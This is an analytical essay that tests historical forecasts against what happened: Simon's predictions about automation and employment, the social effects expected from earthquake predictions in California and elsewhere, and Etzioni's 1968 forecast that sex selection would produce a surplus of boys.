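Simon's technical forecast went further than the committee's. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the passage at length. He later predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". *This week in The History of AI* attributes this prediction to *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), while others cite his 1965 collection, *The Shape of Automation*.

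The deadline was therefore either 1980 or 1985, and the forecast failed on both dates. In 1985 a computer could keep a company's accounts, but no machine could clean the company's offices or replace its sales staff. Even in 2026 no machine can do every job people do.

Simon made a separate economic forecast. He called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. Daniel Bell explained in The New York Review of Books in November 1965 that, on this view, employers choose between people and machines by comparing their costs for each task, so better machines change which tasks people do, but the total number of jobs depends on demand. Bell cited a government survey of ten federal agencies where data-processing machines had affected 1,325,000 employees. Over three years, the machines had displaced 1,600 of them, and only 2 per cent of those, about 32 people, had lost their jobs.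 This is not strong evidence about the whole economy, because the government had a steady need for staff and many private firms did not.

Heilbroner raised a different worry, that people would eventually run out of things they wanted to buy. Simon replied in a letter to the same magazine in May 1966. He expected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, and was confident that human beings, "given a little advance warning", could think of reasonable ways to spend much more than that. He also pointed out that after half a century of rapid technical progress, unemployment was below 4 per cent and falling.

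Incomes rose, as Simon predicted, but by far less than he expected. After inflation, the average American family received only about half of the $28,000 he had forecast for 2006. He expected incomes to double in twenty years, which requires growth of 3.5 per cent a year, but the actual rate was well under 2 per cent. The committee was even further off, because it expected abundance sooner.

### Comparative advantage

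Economists use comparative advantage to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Simon applied the principle to people and machines. In an example that Bell quotes, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Simon expected that bookkeepers would then become a smaller share of employees and stenographers a larger share.

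To see why, suppose that in an hour a person can do either one account or one letter, and a machine can do either 1,000 accounts or 100 letters. In the time the machine takes to write one letter, it could do ten accounts. A person who spends an hour writing a letter therefore frees the machine to do ten more accounts, while a person who spends the hour on accounts adds only one. The machine is much better at both tasks, but it is still worth employing people as long as machine time is scarce.

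The principle can be used to predict which jobs will survive only if we know how good future machines will be at each task. Stenographers had almost disappeared by 2000, because dictation machines and then word processors allowed managers to do without them. Simon offered his ratios only as an illustration, but they would have been a poor guide to choosing a career.

Simon did better in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations in 1985. He argued that people kept their greatest advantage in flexible problem-solving, flexible use of the senses and hands, and the ability to walk to wherever these were needed. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thought the essay's predictions held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known ones about artificial intelligence.

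### When wages could fall below subsistence

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* summarises Simon's view as being that people and machines can both be fully employed "regardless of their relative productivity". This view may be correct, but it leaves out what the people would earn.

No firm will pay a person more for a piece of work than it would pay to have a machine do it. Suppose machine time costs *c* dollars an hour, and the machine is *k* times as fast as a person at the task where its lead is smallest. The hourly wage then cannot be higher than *c*/*k*. In the example above, *k* is 100, so a person writing letters can earn at most $10 an hour if machine time costs $1,000 an hour, and at most $1 if it costs $100.

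The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, and everyone could still have a job. But if food and rent cost the equivalent of $3 an hour, nobody could live on the lower wage. If a desk and a supervisor also cost the firm $2 an hour, it would lose money on the letter writer even if it paid no wage, and Wiener's remark about workers not worth hiring at any price would be literally true.

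This calculation leaves out two things. Cheap machines also make goods cheaper, so a lower wage might buy just as much. People could also, in principle, ignore the machines and keep trading with one another, which would leave them about as well off as before. Wages would therefore fall below subsistence only if three conditions held together. Machines must be able to do essentially every job, including new jobs and those where customers prefer a person. Their owners must be able to keep adding machines until machine time is very cheap. The machines must also need land, energy or materials that people need too, so that their owners can outbid workers for them. If any of these conditions fails, wages could stay level or even rise.

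Horses came close to meeting all of them. In his 1966 review, Leontief imagined a 1907 commission on the prospects for horses. It would have found that employment and oats per horse had both grown for decades, and recommended more spending to keep demand high. In Britain, even the railways had created more work for horses, as the second section described. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and three million horses in 1960, according to *Must-Read*, a post on the Equitable Growth site.

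Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that the standard argument that cheaper production creates new work for whoever it displaces applies to horses as well as to people. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage in something, but the value of their work fell below the cost of keeping them. They also could not carry on as before among themselves, because they owned no pasture. Leontief remarked that any horse that owned stocks and bonds would have prospered. He thought the commission should have asked how the country would divide its income between people who work and people who own machines.

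Automation could have had a much larger effect than cheap atomic power. Wages make up well over half of national income, so the cost-share calculation does not set a low limit on the effect.

### What sixty years of employment can test

Simon's forecast of continued employment held up for the automation that arrived. The number of employed Americans more than doubled between 1964 and 2019. Unemployment did creep up from one business cycle to the next and passed 10 per cent in 1982, but the long rise ended there. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, Leontief's warning had seemed to be on track at that point.

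The end-of-work forecast is untested for machines that can do any job. Two economists in 1965 could have disagreed about such machines. One might have expected people to keep well-paid jobs even then, and the other might have expected wages to collapse, but not before machines could do everything. Both would have predicted high employment for as long as machines could do only some jobs, so the record since 1965 doesn't favor either view. Economists who forecast wages under artificial general intelligence still disagree on the same point.

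Langlois's argument doesn't depend on that record. He expects people to crowd into work that needs judgement, perception and movement, even if engineers learn to build machines with those abilities, because building machines that do one thing very well will usually make economic sense. This may be right, but it depends on general-purpose machines staying expensive compared with people. If one machine that could do many jobs cost less than a worker, a firm would have little reason to keep the worker.

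### Who gained and who lost

Since about 1980, the bigger change has been in what different people earn. Neither Simon nor the committee clearly foresaw this, because they were arguing mainly about whether there would be enough jobs.

Computers were best at routine tasks, which Cortes and Pan (2019), in *Gender occupational segregation and automation*, describe as activities a machine can carry out by following programmed rules. Much of this work was in the middle of the pay scale, on assembly lines and in offices. Heilbroner had identified the office tasks quite accurately. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes his list of newly threatened skills, which begins with sorting, filing, checking and calculating. But he wrongly concluded that human labour in general would become redundant. Firms kept hiring more managers and professionals at the top of the pay scale and more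 cleaners and carers at the bottom.

The gap between graduates' pay and everyone else's then widened, and the wages of many men without degrees stagnated or fell for decades. In the mid-1960s about 3 per cent of American men aged 25 to 54 were neither working nor looking for work. By the mid-2010s it was about 12 per cent. The official unemployment rate leaves these men out. The committee had complained about this omission in 1964 and was right to distrust the figure.

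Women's employment, by contrast, rose. Fewer than half of American women aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in the mid-1960s, and about three-quarters were by 2000. Jaimovich, in *End of Men Rise of Women High Skilled Labor Market*, found that college-educated women became more likely to hold well-paid jobs that depend on thinking, even though the number of such women was growing fast, while college-educated men became less likely to hold them. He favours the explanation that social skills came to matter more in these jobs. Like H. G. Wells, the forecasters of the 1960s overlooked women's work, but they had less excuse because it was already growing quickly.

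It is hard to say how much of this computers caused, because imports, weaker unions and changes in tax and wage policy pushed in a similar direction. Economists still disagree about how much each contributed.

The commission paid more attention than Simon did to the people who lost out. It described how machines had helped cut the number of farmers and farm workers from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and said that many of those who left, often Black families from the South, had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". It warned that if nonwhite workers held the same share of each occupation in 1975 as in 1964, their unemployment rate would be more than five times the national one. They moved into better occupations instead, and the actual ratio was about 1.6. But unemployment was so high overall that their rate was still about 14 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent in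 1964.

Although the committee and the commission disagreed about whether work was ending, both wanted the government to guarantee families a minimum income. The committee wanted it for everyone as a right, because it thought wages would no longer reach enough people. The commission wanted it for families who could not support themselves, and wanted the government to employ people who could work but could not get hired. In 1969, President Nixon proposed a limited income guarantee for families with children. The House of Representatives passed it, but the Senate did not.

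## Earthquake prediction: the disruption expected from a credible warning

In the mid-1970s, seismologists hoped they would soon be able to predict large earthquakes months or years ahead. Two sociologists at the University of Colorado, J. Eugene Haas and Dennis Mileti, wanted to know how a city would react to such a prediction. The forecasts of the end of work had rested mostly on economic theory and national statistics, but Haas and Mileti interviewed officials, business people and families in California. They concluded that a prediction would save many lives but cause a severe local slump before any earthquake came.

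Nobody can yet make the kind of prediction they had in mind, so their forecast as a whole is untested. But people have reacted to several weaker warnings, and we can compare those reactions with parts of the forecast.

### Why prediction seemed close

In 1971 Soviet researchers reported at a scientific meeting in Moscow that they had found warning signs of earthquakes. *Earthquake Prediction Response and Options for Public Policy* (Mileti, Hutton and Sorensen, 1981) describes the most important one. Vibrations travel through rock as a faster wave and a slower wave. The researchers found that the gap between the two arrival times shrank for days, weeks or even months before an earthquake, then returned to normal just before the shock. The longer this change lasted, the larger the earthquake. If they were right, instruments could reveal an earthquake's size and approximate date in advance.

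In February 1975 Chinese officials warned people around the city of Haicheng to expect a strong earthquake within two days. Most people moved into temporary shelters, and officials showed films in the fields to keep them outdoors in freezing weather. About five and a half hours after the warning, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake destroyed or seriously damaged about 90 per cent of the city's buildings, but most people survived because they were outside.

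Chinese scientists failed to predict the Tangshan earthquake of July 1976, which killed at least 240,000 people. The National Research Council's *A Program of Studies on the Socioeconomic Effects of Earthquake Predictions* (1978) reported that American scientists still believed they could make reliable forecasts "within a decade" with enough money and effort.

Seismologists expected to warn of an earthquake months or years ahead, whereas a hurricane warning gives people about a day to act. With that much notice of an earthquake, house prices, construction and employment could change before any earthquake happened.

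### The interviews

Haas described the study in *The Impact of Earthquake Prediction* (Engineering & Science, 1977). He and his colleagues first asked seismologists what the early predictions would probably be like. They took the answers to the large news organisations, then to federal and state agencies, then to big companies. Finally they talked to local journalists, officials and firms in two Californian communities, with populations of about a million and about half a million, and to families in one of them. At each stage they summarised for the interviewees what they had already learned, so a banker could say how the bank would lend if insurers had stopped selling cover, without having to guess what insurers would do.

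The study covered about 200 organisations and more than 200 families, with more than 1,000 interviews in all. The researchers worried that people would give off-the-cuff answers, so they began with informal conversations, wrote up the main trends as two short scenarios, and sent these back for correction. About two weeks later they returned with standard questions. In the meantime some respondents had telephoned friends at banks and insurance companies to compare plans, as Haas had hoped. Families heard the main findings on tape, looked at charts, and also had two weeks to think.

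### Two years of waiting

The scenario for the larger of the two imagined earthquakes begins with odd readings in July 1977. Journalists press a couple of seismologists, who give a 25 per cent chance of a damaging earthquake within about three years. According to Time's *Forecast* (1977), about a fifth of homeowners then try to buy earthquake insurance for the first time.

In August 1978, scientists issue the first official prediction, a 50 per cent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in September or October 1980, and a state panel endorses it. The state insurance commissioner stops the sale of new earthquake policies in the area so that companies can pay their existing customers. Mortgages become scarce. Builders finish current projects but start no new ones, and unemployment in the building trades approaches 80 per cent. Newspaper maps of the expected damage push down property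 values.

About a quarter of families put off buying things like cars and refrigerators. Within about nine months the city is collecting less sales tax, and officials are considering cuts to parks and libraries. Within a year a third of homeowners have asked for a lower tax valuation, which threatens the city's other main source of income.

In November 1979 scientists raise the probability to 80 per cent and narrow the date to September. A few national firms leave. One insurance company was prepared to lose up to half the value of a $2 million computer centre to move. Most employers think their buildings would survive, but many decide to close for the month because they don't know whether they would be legally liable for injured staff and don't want deaths on their consciences. By the end of August 1980 about a tenth of the families have moved away for good and another half have left temporarily.

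Haas expected very few casualties, mainly because so many people would be somewhere else, and much less damage to property than without a warning. But he expected serious economic harm unless governments prepared for it, for example by arranging for some mortgage money to remain available.

His account ends before anyone learns whether the earthquake happens. If the scientists' probabilities were right, no earthquake would follow in half the cities that suffered a slump after a 50 per cent prediction, or in a fifth of those that emptied after an 80 per cent prediction.

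Haas and Mileti's respondents make cautious decisions that are sensible for each of them but ruin the local economy when everyone makes them at once. None of them panics, whereas British officials before 1939 had expected terrified crowds.

### Two more optimistic assessments

A National Academy of Sciences panel under the sociologist Ralph Turner had considered the same question in *Earthquake prediction and public policy* (1975). *Time* reported that year that the panel strongly disagreed with politicians and scientists who thought warnings would do more harm than the earthquakes by causing panic and economic paralysis. But the National Research Council quotes the panel as saying that a wrong prediction and a bad response, together with the earthquake, might cost more than an unpredicted earthquake. The panel and Haas therefore differed mostly in how much economic damage they thought likely,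 and neither expected panic.

Weisbecker, Stoneman and colleagues (1977) reported on a Stanford Research Institute technology assessment in *Earthquake Prediction, Uncertainty, and Policies for the Future*. They agreed that a prediction more than a few weeks ahead could disrupt a community, but thought the losses might be temporary or matched by gains elsewhere, so that the country as a whole might lose nothing. For example, a family that leaves one Californian city still buys groceries in another. This is a good reason not to count all of a city's losses as national losses, but a resident who sold a house at half price would still be worse off.

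Weisbecker and colleagues collected no new data on how people would react, but they assessed the technology more accurately than most seismologists did. They wrote that prediction might take decades or even centuries to mature, and that stronger buildings should remain the main defence.

### Insurers did stop selling

Much of the slump in the scenario follows from the insurance commissioner's decision, and simple arithmetic makes that decision plausible. A company that charges $40 a year for $20,000 of earthquake cover on a house collects $80 in two years. If there is a 50 per cent chance of an earthquake in that time that does $2,000 of damage to the house, the company should expect to pay out $1,000. No company could go on selling at the old price, especially as an earthquake would bring thousands of such claims at once.

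Insurers have reacted this way to much weaker predictions. In April 1976 a seismologist at a Californian university suggested that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6.5 would strike near Los Angeles within a year. He called this a test of a hypothesis, but newspapers reported it as a prediction. Mileti and colleagues found that several large insurers stopped or delayed selling new earthquake policies, and one cancelled earthquake cover on all its existing home policies.

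That January, a psychic had predicted an earthquake of magnitude 8 for Wilmington, North Carolina, and a geology professor had said that this agreed with his own findings. Agents in the area sold about 6,000 earthquake policies, and three national companies stopped selling them during the rush. Yet 72 per cent of the 181 local families that researchers interviewed did not find the prediction even slightly credible.

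The forecast that insurers would withdraw therefore came true on a small scale. Both warnings ended too soon to show whether mortgage lending and building would also have declined.

The government might also have acted faster than Haas and Mileti expected. In their scenario, Congress begins hearings on alternatives to private insurance only about a year after the official prediction. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, most of California's home insurers restricted or stopped sales of new policies, and within three years the state had set up its own earthquake insurer. But the state was responding to a real disaster, and politicians might have been slower to act on a prediction.

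### House prices, visitors and spending

Haas and Mileti checked some of their findings against a warning in Kawasaki, an industrial city near Tokyo. In December 1974 a committee of Japanese scientists announced that the ground there was rising. One member told reporters that if this meant an earthquake was coming, it might strike in about a year with a magnitude of 6.2 to 6.4. Land prices in Kawasaki stopped rising for a time while prices nearby kept climbing, and Mileti and colleagues could find no cause other than the warning. But hardly anyone considered leaving. The city in the scenario cuts its services, while Kawasaki used the warning to ask for 30 times as much money for safer schools, some of which it needed anyway. The scientists later decided that the ground was probably rising because industry had stopped pumping out groundwater.

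Lima had a far more frightening warning from Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the United States Bureau of Mines, who predicted that one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded would strike off the Peruvian coast in 1981. Peruvians learned of the prediction in late 1979. In February 1980 the Peruvian Red Cross asked the United States for supplies including 100,000 body bags, and the request leaked to the press.

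Accounts of what happened next differ. *Socioeconomic reverberations of earthquake prediction* (Olson and Olson, 2001) found widespread anxiety but relatively modest changes in behaviour. Companies reviewed their emergency plans, and insurance coverage rose significantly nationwide for a time. *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* (Hough, 2010) quotes a more dramatic report by John Filson, an American official who went to Lima to reassure people. He arrived three days before 28 June 1981, the date for which Brady had by then predicted a first large shock. Filson wrote that property values had "fallen drastically", that many people who could afford it had left for the weekend, and that his hotel had about a third of its normal bookings.

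Filson's report is good evidence about one hotel on one weekend, but on property values he was probably repeating what people had told him. Olson and Olson looked at the period from 1979 to 1981. The two accounts are compatible if many people changed their plans for a few days but few made lasting changes. The predicted earthquake did not happen on the 28th, and Brady withdrew the prediction in July.

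The heaviest reported losses came from the warning with the least scientific basis. In 1977 three seismologists published a forecast of a large earthquake on the coast of Oaxaca in southern Mexico, because the area had been unusually quiet, but they gave no date. Early in 1978 two non-scientists wrote to the Mexican president predicting an earthquake in the small town of Pinotepa Nacional on 23 April. The story grew to include a tsunami, and about a fifth of the inhabitants decided to leave. Garza and Lomnitz (1979), in *The Oaxaca gap*, judged the losses comparable to those expected from a real earthquake.

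The Pinotepa case therefore fits poorly with one of Haas's findings, that a prediction's source matters more than anything else. Perhaps people in the town thought the warning came from the seismologists, whose article was behind it. The warning's exact date may also have made it easier to act on.

Nothing happened on 23 April, but an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck Oaxaca that November. *The Oaxaca, Mexico, Earthquake of 29 November 1978* places it where the three seismologists had forecast. In *Trapping an Earthquake*, McNally (1979) treated this as an example of the scientific method at work in a young science. Garza and Lomnitz were less impressed, because they calculated that chance alone would produce a similar quiet period in at least one of every 20 sets of records.

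In the early 1980s the US Geological Survey issued notices that the area around Mammoth Lakes, a Californian ski resort, faced a risk of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. *Earthquake and volcano hazard notices* (Bernknopf, Brookshire and Thayer, 1990) found that the notices affected investment but not the number of visitors. It also found that people thought homes had lost value, which is weaker evidence of a loss than a fall in sale prices would be.

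It makes sense that investors reacted and skiers did not. Suppose a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years and is equally likely to come in any week. The chance that it happens during a one-week visit is about one in 1,000, compared with one in two for someone who owns a house there for the whole ten years. In Lima the warning was for a particular day, so visitors had much more reason to stay away.

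### Parkfield

In April 1985, the US Geological Survey issued the first American earthquake prediction approved by both the national and the state evaluation councils. It gave a chance of more than 90 per cent that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike near Parkfield, in central California, by 1993. There was also some chance that it would reach magnitude 7. The state later sent a brochure to more than 122,000 households.

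*Risk Communication and Public Response to the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Mileti, Fitzpatrick and Farhar, 1990) reports a survey of three towns in the area. Between 10 and 20 per cent of respondents, depending on the town, had bought earthquake insurance, and 7 to 17 per cent had bolted their house to its foundation. Fewer had put off large purchases or investments. In Coalinga, which an earthquake had badly damaged in 1983, 43 per cent of respondents thought the prediction had done some harm, such as to the local economy, but the survey did not measure the economy directly.

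In October 1992 a small earthquake near Parkfield set off the highest level of alert. For the next 72 hours, officials told people that there was at least a 37 per cent chance of the predicted earthquake. Fitzpatrick and O'Brien arrived on the second day and talked to officials, shopkeepers and residents in 13 towns for *Social Response to the First "A" Alert of the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction* (1992). They found no panic. Fire crews parked their engines outside, schools held drills, and people bought bottled water and batteries until shops in Coalinga ran out. Otherwise, people mostly kept to their routines, and the predicted earthquake did not come.

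This supports the Turner panel's doubts about panic, though Fitzpatrick and O'Brien warn against generalising from it. Their interviews were informal, few people live in the area, and residents had been hearing about earthquakes for seven years. The alert was much too short to test the forecast of a slump.

### Why none of these is a full test

Haas and Mileti's forecast depends on a combination of conditions that none of these warnings met.

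| Warning | Scientific backing | Notice | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and Mileti's scenario | Official: 50 per cent, then 80 | Two years | City of half a million to a million |
| Pinotepa, 1978 | None for the date | About three months | Small town |
| Lima, 1981 | American council rejected it in January 1981 | More than a year, with shifting dates | More than four million people |
| Mammoth Lakes, early 1980s | Official, but no date | Open-ended | Small resort |
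| Parkfield, 1985 | Official: over 90 per cent | Up to eight years | Villages and small towns |
| Parkfield, 1992 | Official: at least 37 per cent | Three days | Villages and small towns |

The Parkfield prediction of 1985 comes closest to a credible warning, since it had strong backing and gave years of notice. But most people expected a moderate earthquake that would break windows and chimneys, in an area with few large buildings. The village of Parkfield had about 34 residents.

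The best prediction was for a sparsely populated place partly because of where scientists had put their instruments. The National Academies' *Social Implications* (1976) explains that the instruments were in areas with frequent earthquakes, so the first successful predictions would probably be for areas where few people lived.

Japan had a more recent and much larger warning in August 2024. After a magnitude 7.1 earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned for a week that a huge earthquake off the country's Pacific coast had become more likely. Some travellers cancelled hotel bookings and some trains ran more slowly, but there was no mass departure. However, the agency put the chance at only about one in 200, so most people had little reason to leave.

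The mild reactions in most of these cases are therefore weak evidence against Haas and Mileti's scenario. People at Parkfield kept buying refrigerators, perhaps because they expected only minor damage. Pinotepa is also weak evidence for the scenario, because a few frightening weeks in a small town are not much like a two-year slump in a city.

### Asking people what they would do

Haas and Mileti's method worked best for organisations with rules to follow and money to protect. Insurance executives, for example, know fairly well how much their companies can afford to lose, and insurers did more or less what the interviews suggested.

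Some of the families' answers also look reasonable. About a fifth of homeowners in the scenario try to buy insurance at the first hint of danger, and 10 to 20 per cent of the people surveyed around Parkfield did buy it. More than half of families in the scenario eventually put off expensive purchases, but this was much less common around Parkfield. The families may have overstated what they would do, or the people around Parkfield may just have had less to fear from a smaller earthquake.

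People can tell an interviewer that they would leave town without giving anything up, but actually leaving may mean losing rent, wages and a place at school for their children. Surveys that ask couples whether they would choose the sex of a child have the same weakness. Having two weeks to reflect probably helped, but respondents could not use that time to experience life under an earthquake prediction.

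Showing people one another's answers made the scenario more realistic, because a bank's plans depend on what insurers do. But it also made later answers depend on earlier ones. If the insurance commissioner had found a way to keep policies on sale, the bankers, builders and families might all have answered differently. The more than 1,000 interviews are therefore much weaker evidence about whether the slump would happen than 1,000 independent interviews would be.

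Families also influence one another. In their Parkfield survey, Mileti and colleagues found that people did more to prepare if their friends and neighbours had prepared. Someone interviewed alone cannot know whether their neighbours will leave. If most families would leave only after enough others had, a small difference in how many left at first could determine whether a tenth or half of the city left.

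In 1977, Haas wrote that the consequences he described "will occur unless we take some prior action". Four years later, Mileti and two new co-authors called the same scenario speculative and said it "must not be conceived of as what will happen". By then seismologists had begun to doubt the theory behind long-range predictions, and thought that predictions might give only a few days' notice. Mileti and colleagues pointed out that this would leave too little time for many of the reactions they had studied.

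### Can anyone predict earthquakes now?

The promise of reliable prediction within a decade failed. Hough, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, wrote in 2010 that prediction had proved harder than many people believed in the 1970s. Scientists still cannot name the month, place and size of a large earthquake a year or two in advance, so Haas and Mileti's forecast for a city that receives such a prediction remains untested.

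Short of predicting an earthquake, seismologists can detect one as it starts and give people a few seconds' warning to take cover before the strongest shaking. They can also estimate the chance of an earthquake over several decades. The US Geological Survey has put the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043 at 72 per cent. That is higher than the probability that halts construction in the scenario, yet people still pay some of the highest house prices in the country to live there. Buyers evidently worry much less about a chance spread over 30 years than Haas and Mileti's respondents expected to worry about an earthquake predicted for one particular autumn.

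The earthquake predicted for Parkfield came on 28 September 2004, eleven years late. It had a magnitude of 6.0 and struck within one of the densest networks of earthquake instruments in the world, but scientists had seen nothing beforehand that would have let them warn anyone.

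## Choosing the sex of children: a forecast made before there was a practical method

In 1968 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni warned in the journal *Science* that Americans might soon be able to choose the sex of their children and would choose too many boys. His forecast had the same weakness as the earthquake interviews, since it relied partly on what people said they wanted from something they had never had. But the technology it assumed came much closer to being available. Within twenty years, parents could cheaply find out the sex of a fetus and have an abortion if they wanted the other sex. Millions of parents in Asia did so, but apparently very few in the United States.

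### How Etzioni reached a surplus of boys

No practical method existed in 1968, but biologists had just learned to tell the sex of rabbit embryos a few days after conception and transfer only the ones they wanted. In August, Science News wrote that if the procedure worked easily in people, there might be "imbalances, even fads" in what parents chose. Etzioni, too, expected parents to choose at or around conception.

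He estimated what they would choose from surveys of what Americans wanted. In one from around 1930, 55 students hoped for a total of 86 sons and 52 daughters, or 165 boys for every 100 girls. Families' behaviour also provided evidence, because if parents keep trying until they have a son, their last child should be a boy more often than chance would suggest. In *Sex Selection*, the lawyer Owen Jones (1992) cites a study of 5,466 completed American families that found 117 boys for every 100 girls among last children. The normal ratio is about 105, so parents' behaviour suggested a much weaker preference than the students' answers did.

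Later accounts give different figures for the surplus of boys. According to Jones, Etzioni expected about 110 boys per 100 girls. Rinehart, in *Sex Preselection Not Yet Practical*, gives a higher figure, about 121 per 100, but describes it as a shift that would be enough to change society. Etzioni may have meant the first figure as his forecast and the second as an illustration.

Etzioni thought such a surplus would bring later marriage, more men who never married, more prostitution, more homosexuality among men, and more crime. He expected cultural life to suffer because women read more books and went to more plays than men did. American men then voted Democratic more often than women did, so he thought the loss of women's votes might leave the Republicans too weak to compete. That last forecast would have been wrong even if the extra boys had been born, because American men have voted Republican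 more often than women since 1980.

Much of this reasoning assumes that there would be more men but that men and women would behave as they do now. On that assumption, the effect is fairly small. If men commit 85 per cent of crimes, raising the male share of the population from 51.2 to 54.75 per cent would increase crime by about 5 per cent. American violent crime more than doubled between 1968 and 1991 and then roughly halved, while the sex ratio at birth stayed normal, so nobody would have noticed a change of 5 per cent. For crime to rise much more than that, men would have to behave worse when women are scarce.

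### Two forecasts from the 1970s

In *Sex Preselection in the United States* (1974), the demographers Charles Westoff and Ronald Rindfuss expected a surplus of boys that would soon correct itself. Many American couples wanted a boy first, but most also wanted a girl.

Suppose that half of all births are first children and half are second children. Parents choose 171 boys per 100 girls for their first child, the ratio that Jones cites from surveys of American women in the 1970s, and then always choose the opposite sex for their second. At first, the couples having a second child are those who couldn't choose the sex of their first, so about half of them choose a girl. The overall ratio jumps to about 127 boys per 100 girls. A few years later, the couples who chose the sex of their first child have their second, and the extra girls among second children cancel out the extra boys among first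 children.

Rinehart, writing in about 1975 for *Population Reports*, a bulletin for family planning workers, was more sceptical. He reviewed methods from douches to spinning sperm in a centrifuge, and found only one that worked. A doctor could draw off fluid from around the fetus (amniocentesis), test the cells in it, and perform an abortion if the parents wanted the other sex. But doctors could not safely take the fluid until the sixteenth week, by which time abortion was more expensive and more dangerous. In one survey, only 5 per cent of American doctors would do the test for this purpose. Rinehart concluded that abortion for sex selection was "unlikely to become popular".

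He knew how badly some parents wanted sons. He cited a 1971 survey in South Korea in which 53 per cent of women said they would keep having children until they had a boy. A quarter of the women in Seoul said they would let their husbands take a concubine if they had no sons themselves. But he doubted that complicated methods would spread in developing countries, where the wish for sons was strongest.

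Events in India were already proving him wrong. Jones reports that the authorities banned sex tests from government hospitals in the 1970s after learning that 300 women who asked for amniocentesis all wanted an abortion if the fetus was a girl.

### The surplus in Asia

According to Eberstadt (2011), large populations usually had 103 to 106 newborn boys for every 100 newborn girls until the 1980s. The ratio then rose well above this range in several Asian countries. The Asian figures in this table come from The Economist's *The stunning decline of the preference for having boys* (2025), and the American figure for 2000 comes from the President's Council on Bioethics' staff paper *Ethical Aspects of Sex Control* (2003).

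| Country | Boys per 100 girls at birth, earlier | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 115.7 (1990) | About 105 |
| China | 117.8 (2006) | 109.8 (2024) |
| India | 109.6 (2010) | 106.8 (2024) |
| United States | 104.8 (2000) | About 105 |

A ratio of 117.8 boys per 100 girls, instead of 105, means that about 11 per cent of the expected girls are missing. Some of China's missing girls were alive but unregistered because their parents hid them from officials enforcing the limit on family size. So the true ratio was probably lower than the official one, though still far from normal.

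National averages also don't show how selectively parents used the tests. *Sex Ratio at Birth in India, Its Relation to Birth Order* reports that among second children born at one Indian hospital, there were about 139 boys per 100 girls if the first child was a girl, but only 98 if the first was a boy. Most of these parents seem to have wanted at least one son, and many left the first birth to chance.

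This helps to explain why the surplus appeared as families got smaller. A couple with two children has a nearly one in four chance of having no son, compared with about one in 75 for a couple with six. Some forecasters in the 1970s had expected sex selection to make families smaller, because parents would no longer need to keep trying for a boy. They gave less thought to the reverse, that parents who wanted few children would have more reason to choose their sex.

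In China, *Sex selection and non‐invasive prenatal testing*, a review, attributes about 40 to 50 per cent of the rise in the ratio of boys to girls since the 1980s to ultrasound. In *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China*, Almond, Li and Zhang (2013) compared 914 counties that had moved from collective to family farming in different years. Within four years of the reform, the ratio for second children with an older sister rose from 1.1 to 1.3 boys per girl. They estimated that land reform accounted for about half of the rise in rural China between 1978 and 1986. The two estimates cover different periods, and the causes probably reinforced each other. The reform made many farming families richer, so they could more easily pay for a test or a journey to a clinic.

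### What ultrasound changed

Ultrasound made it much easier to learn the sex of a fetus because it required no needle or laboratory. But it did not allow much earlier abortions. The President's Council staff paper says it revealed the sex at 15 to 16 weeks, compared with 16 to 18 weeks for amniocentesis. Rinehart's main objection therefore still applied, yet parents who badly wanted a son had abortions anyway. Jones quotes a Chinese peasant who thought ultrasound "really worthwhile" although his wife had gone through four abortions before having a son.

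Rinehart was wrong even about the older method. By 1987 Bombay had 258 clinics offering amniocentesis. Indian clinics told parents it was better to spend 500 rupees now than 50,000 later, meaning a daughter's dowry. Reason's *sex selection* (2001) describes how cheap mobile clinics then brought ultrasound to villages in India and China. By comparison, an American company that sorted sperm charged about $2,300 per attempt in 2003, and only 73 per cent of the couples who wanted a boy got one.

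Ultrasound also made sex selection hard to ban, because hospitals needed the machines for ordinary care and a doctor could reveal the sex of a fetus with a nod. India banned sex tests nationally in 1994, but the sex ratio was still well above normal sixteen years later. A ban on choosing sex at conception might have been easier to enforce, since only a few specialised laboratories could have offered the service.

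A couple can choose at conception only if they have planned the pregnancy, and Rinehart noted that 44 per cent of American pregnancies in the late 1960s were unplanned. Ultrasound can reveal the sex of a fetus whether or not the pregnancy was planned. It also changed who could take part in the decision. A husband or his parents could press a pregnant woman to have an abortion once they knew she was carrying a girl, although she alone faced the medical risk.

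The most important difference was probably how much parents had to want a son before they would act. Someone with a slight preference might take a pill to have a boy, but few people would have an abortion at four months for the same reason. The surveys recorded which sex Americans preferred, but not what they would be willing to do to have a child of that sex.

### Why there was no American surplus

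The surplus of boys that Etzioni forecast did not occur in the United States with the methods that became available. His forecast is untested for a cheap and reliable method at conception, because nobody has invented one. Abortion became legal throughout the country in 1973, and amniocentesis and ultrasound followed. Advisory groups in 1979 and 1983 disapproved of using tests to choose a child's sex but opposed a legal ban, so the law does not explain why so few Americans used them for that purpose.

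The sex ratio at birth did move slightly. Marcus, Kiely and colleagues found that between 1969 and 1995 the share of boys fell among white newborns and rose among black newborns. White parents had most of the country's children, and if Etzioni had been right about their wishes, the share of boys among their newborns should have risen.

The survey questions were part of the problem. In one survey in the 1950s, 92 per cent of men and 66 per cent of women wanted a boy if they could have only one child. But most American parents had more than one, and a question about an only child could not show whether people wanted both boys and girls. *Social and Psychological Factors Affecting Fertility*, a study published before Etzioni wrote, mentions earlier research in which more people wanted children of both sexes than favoured one sex.

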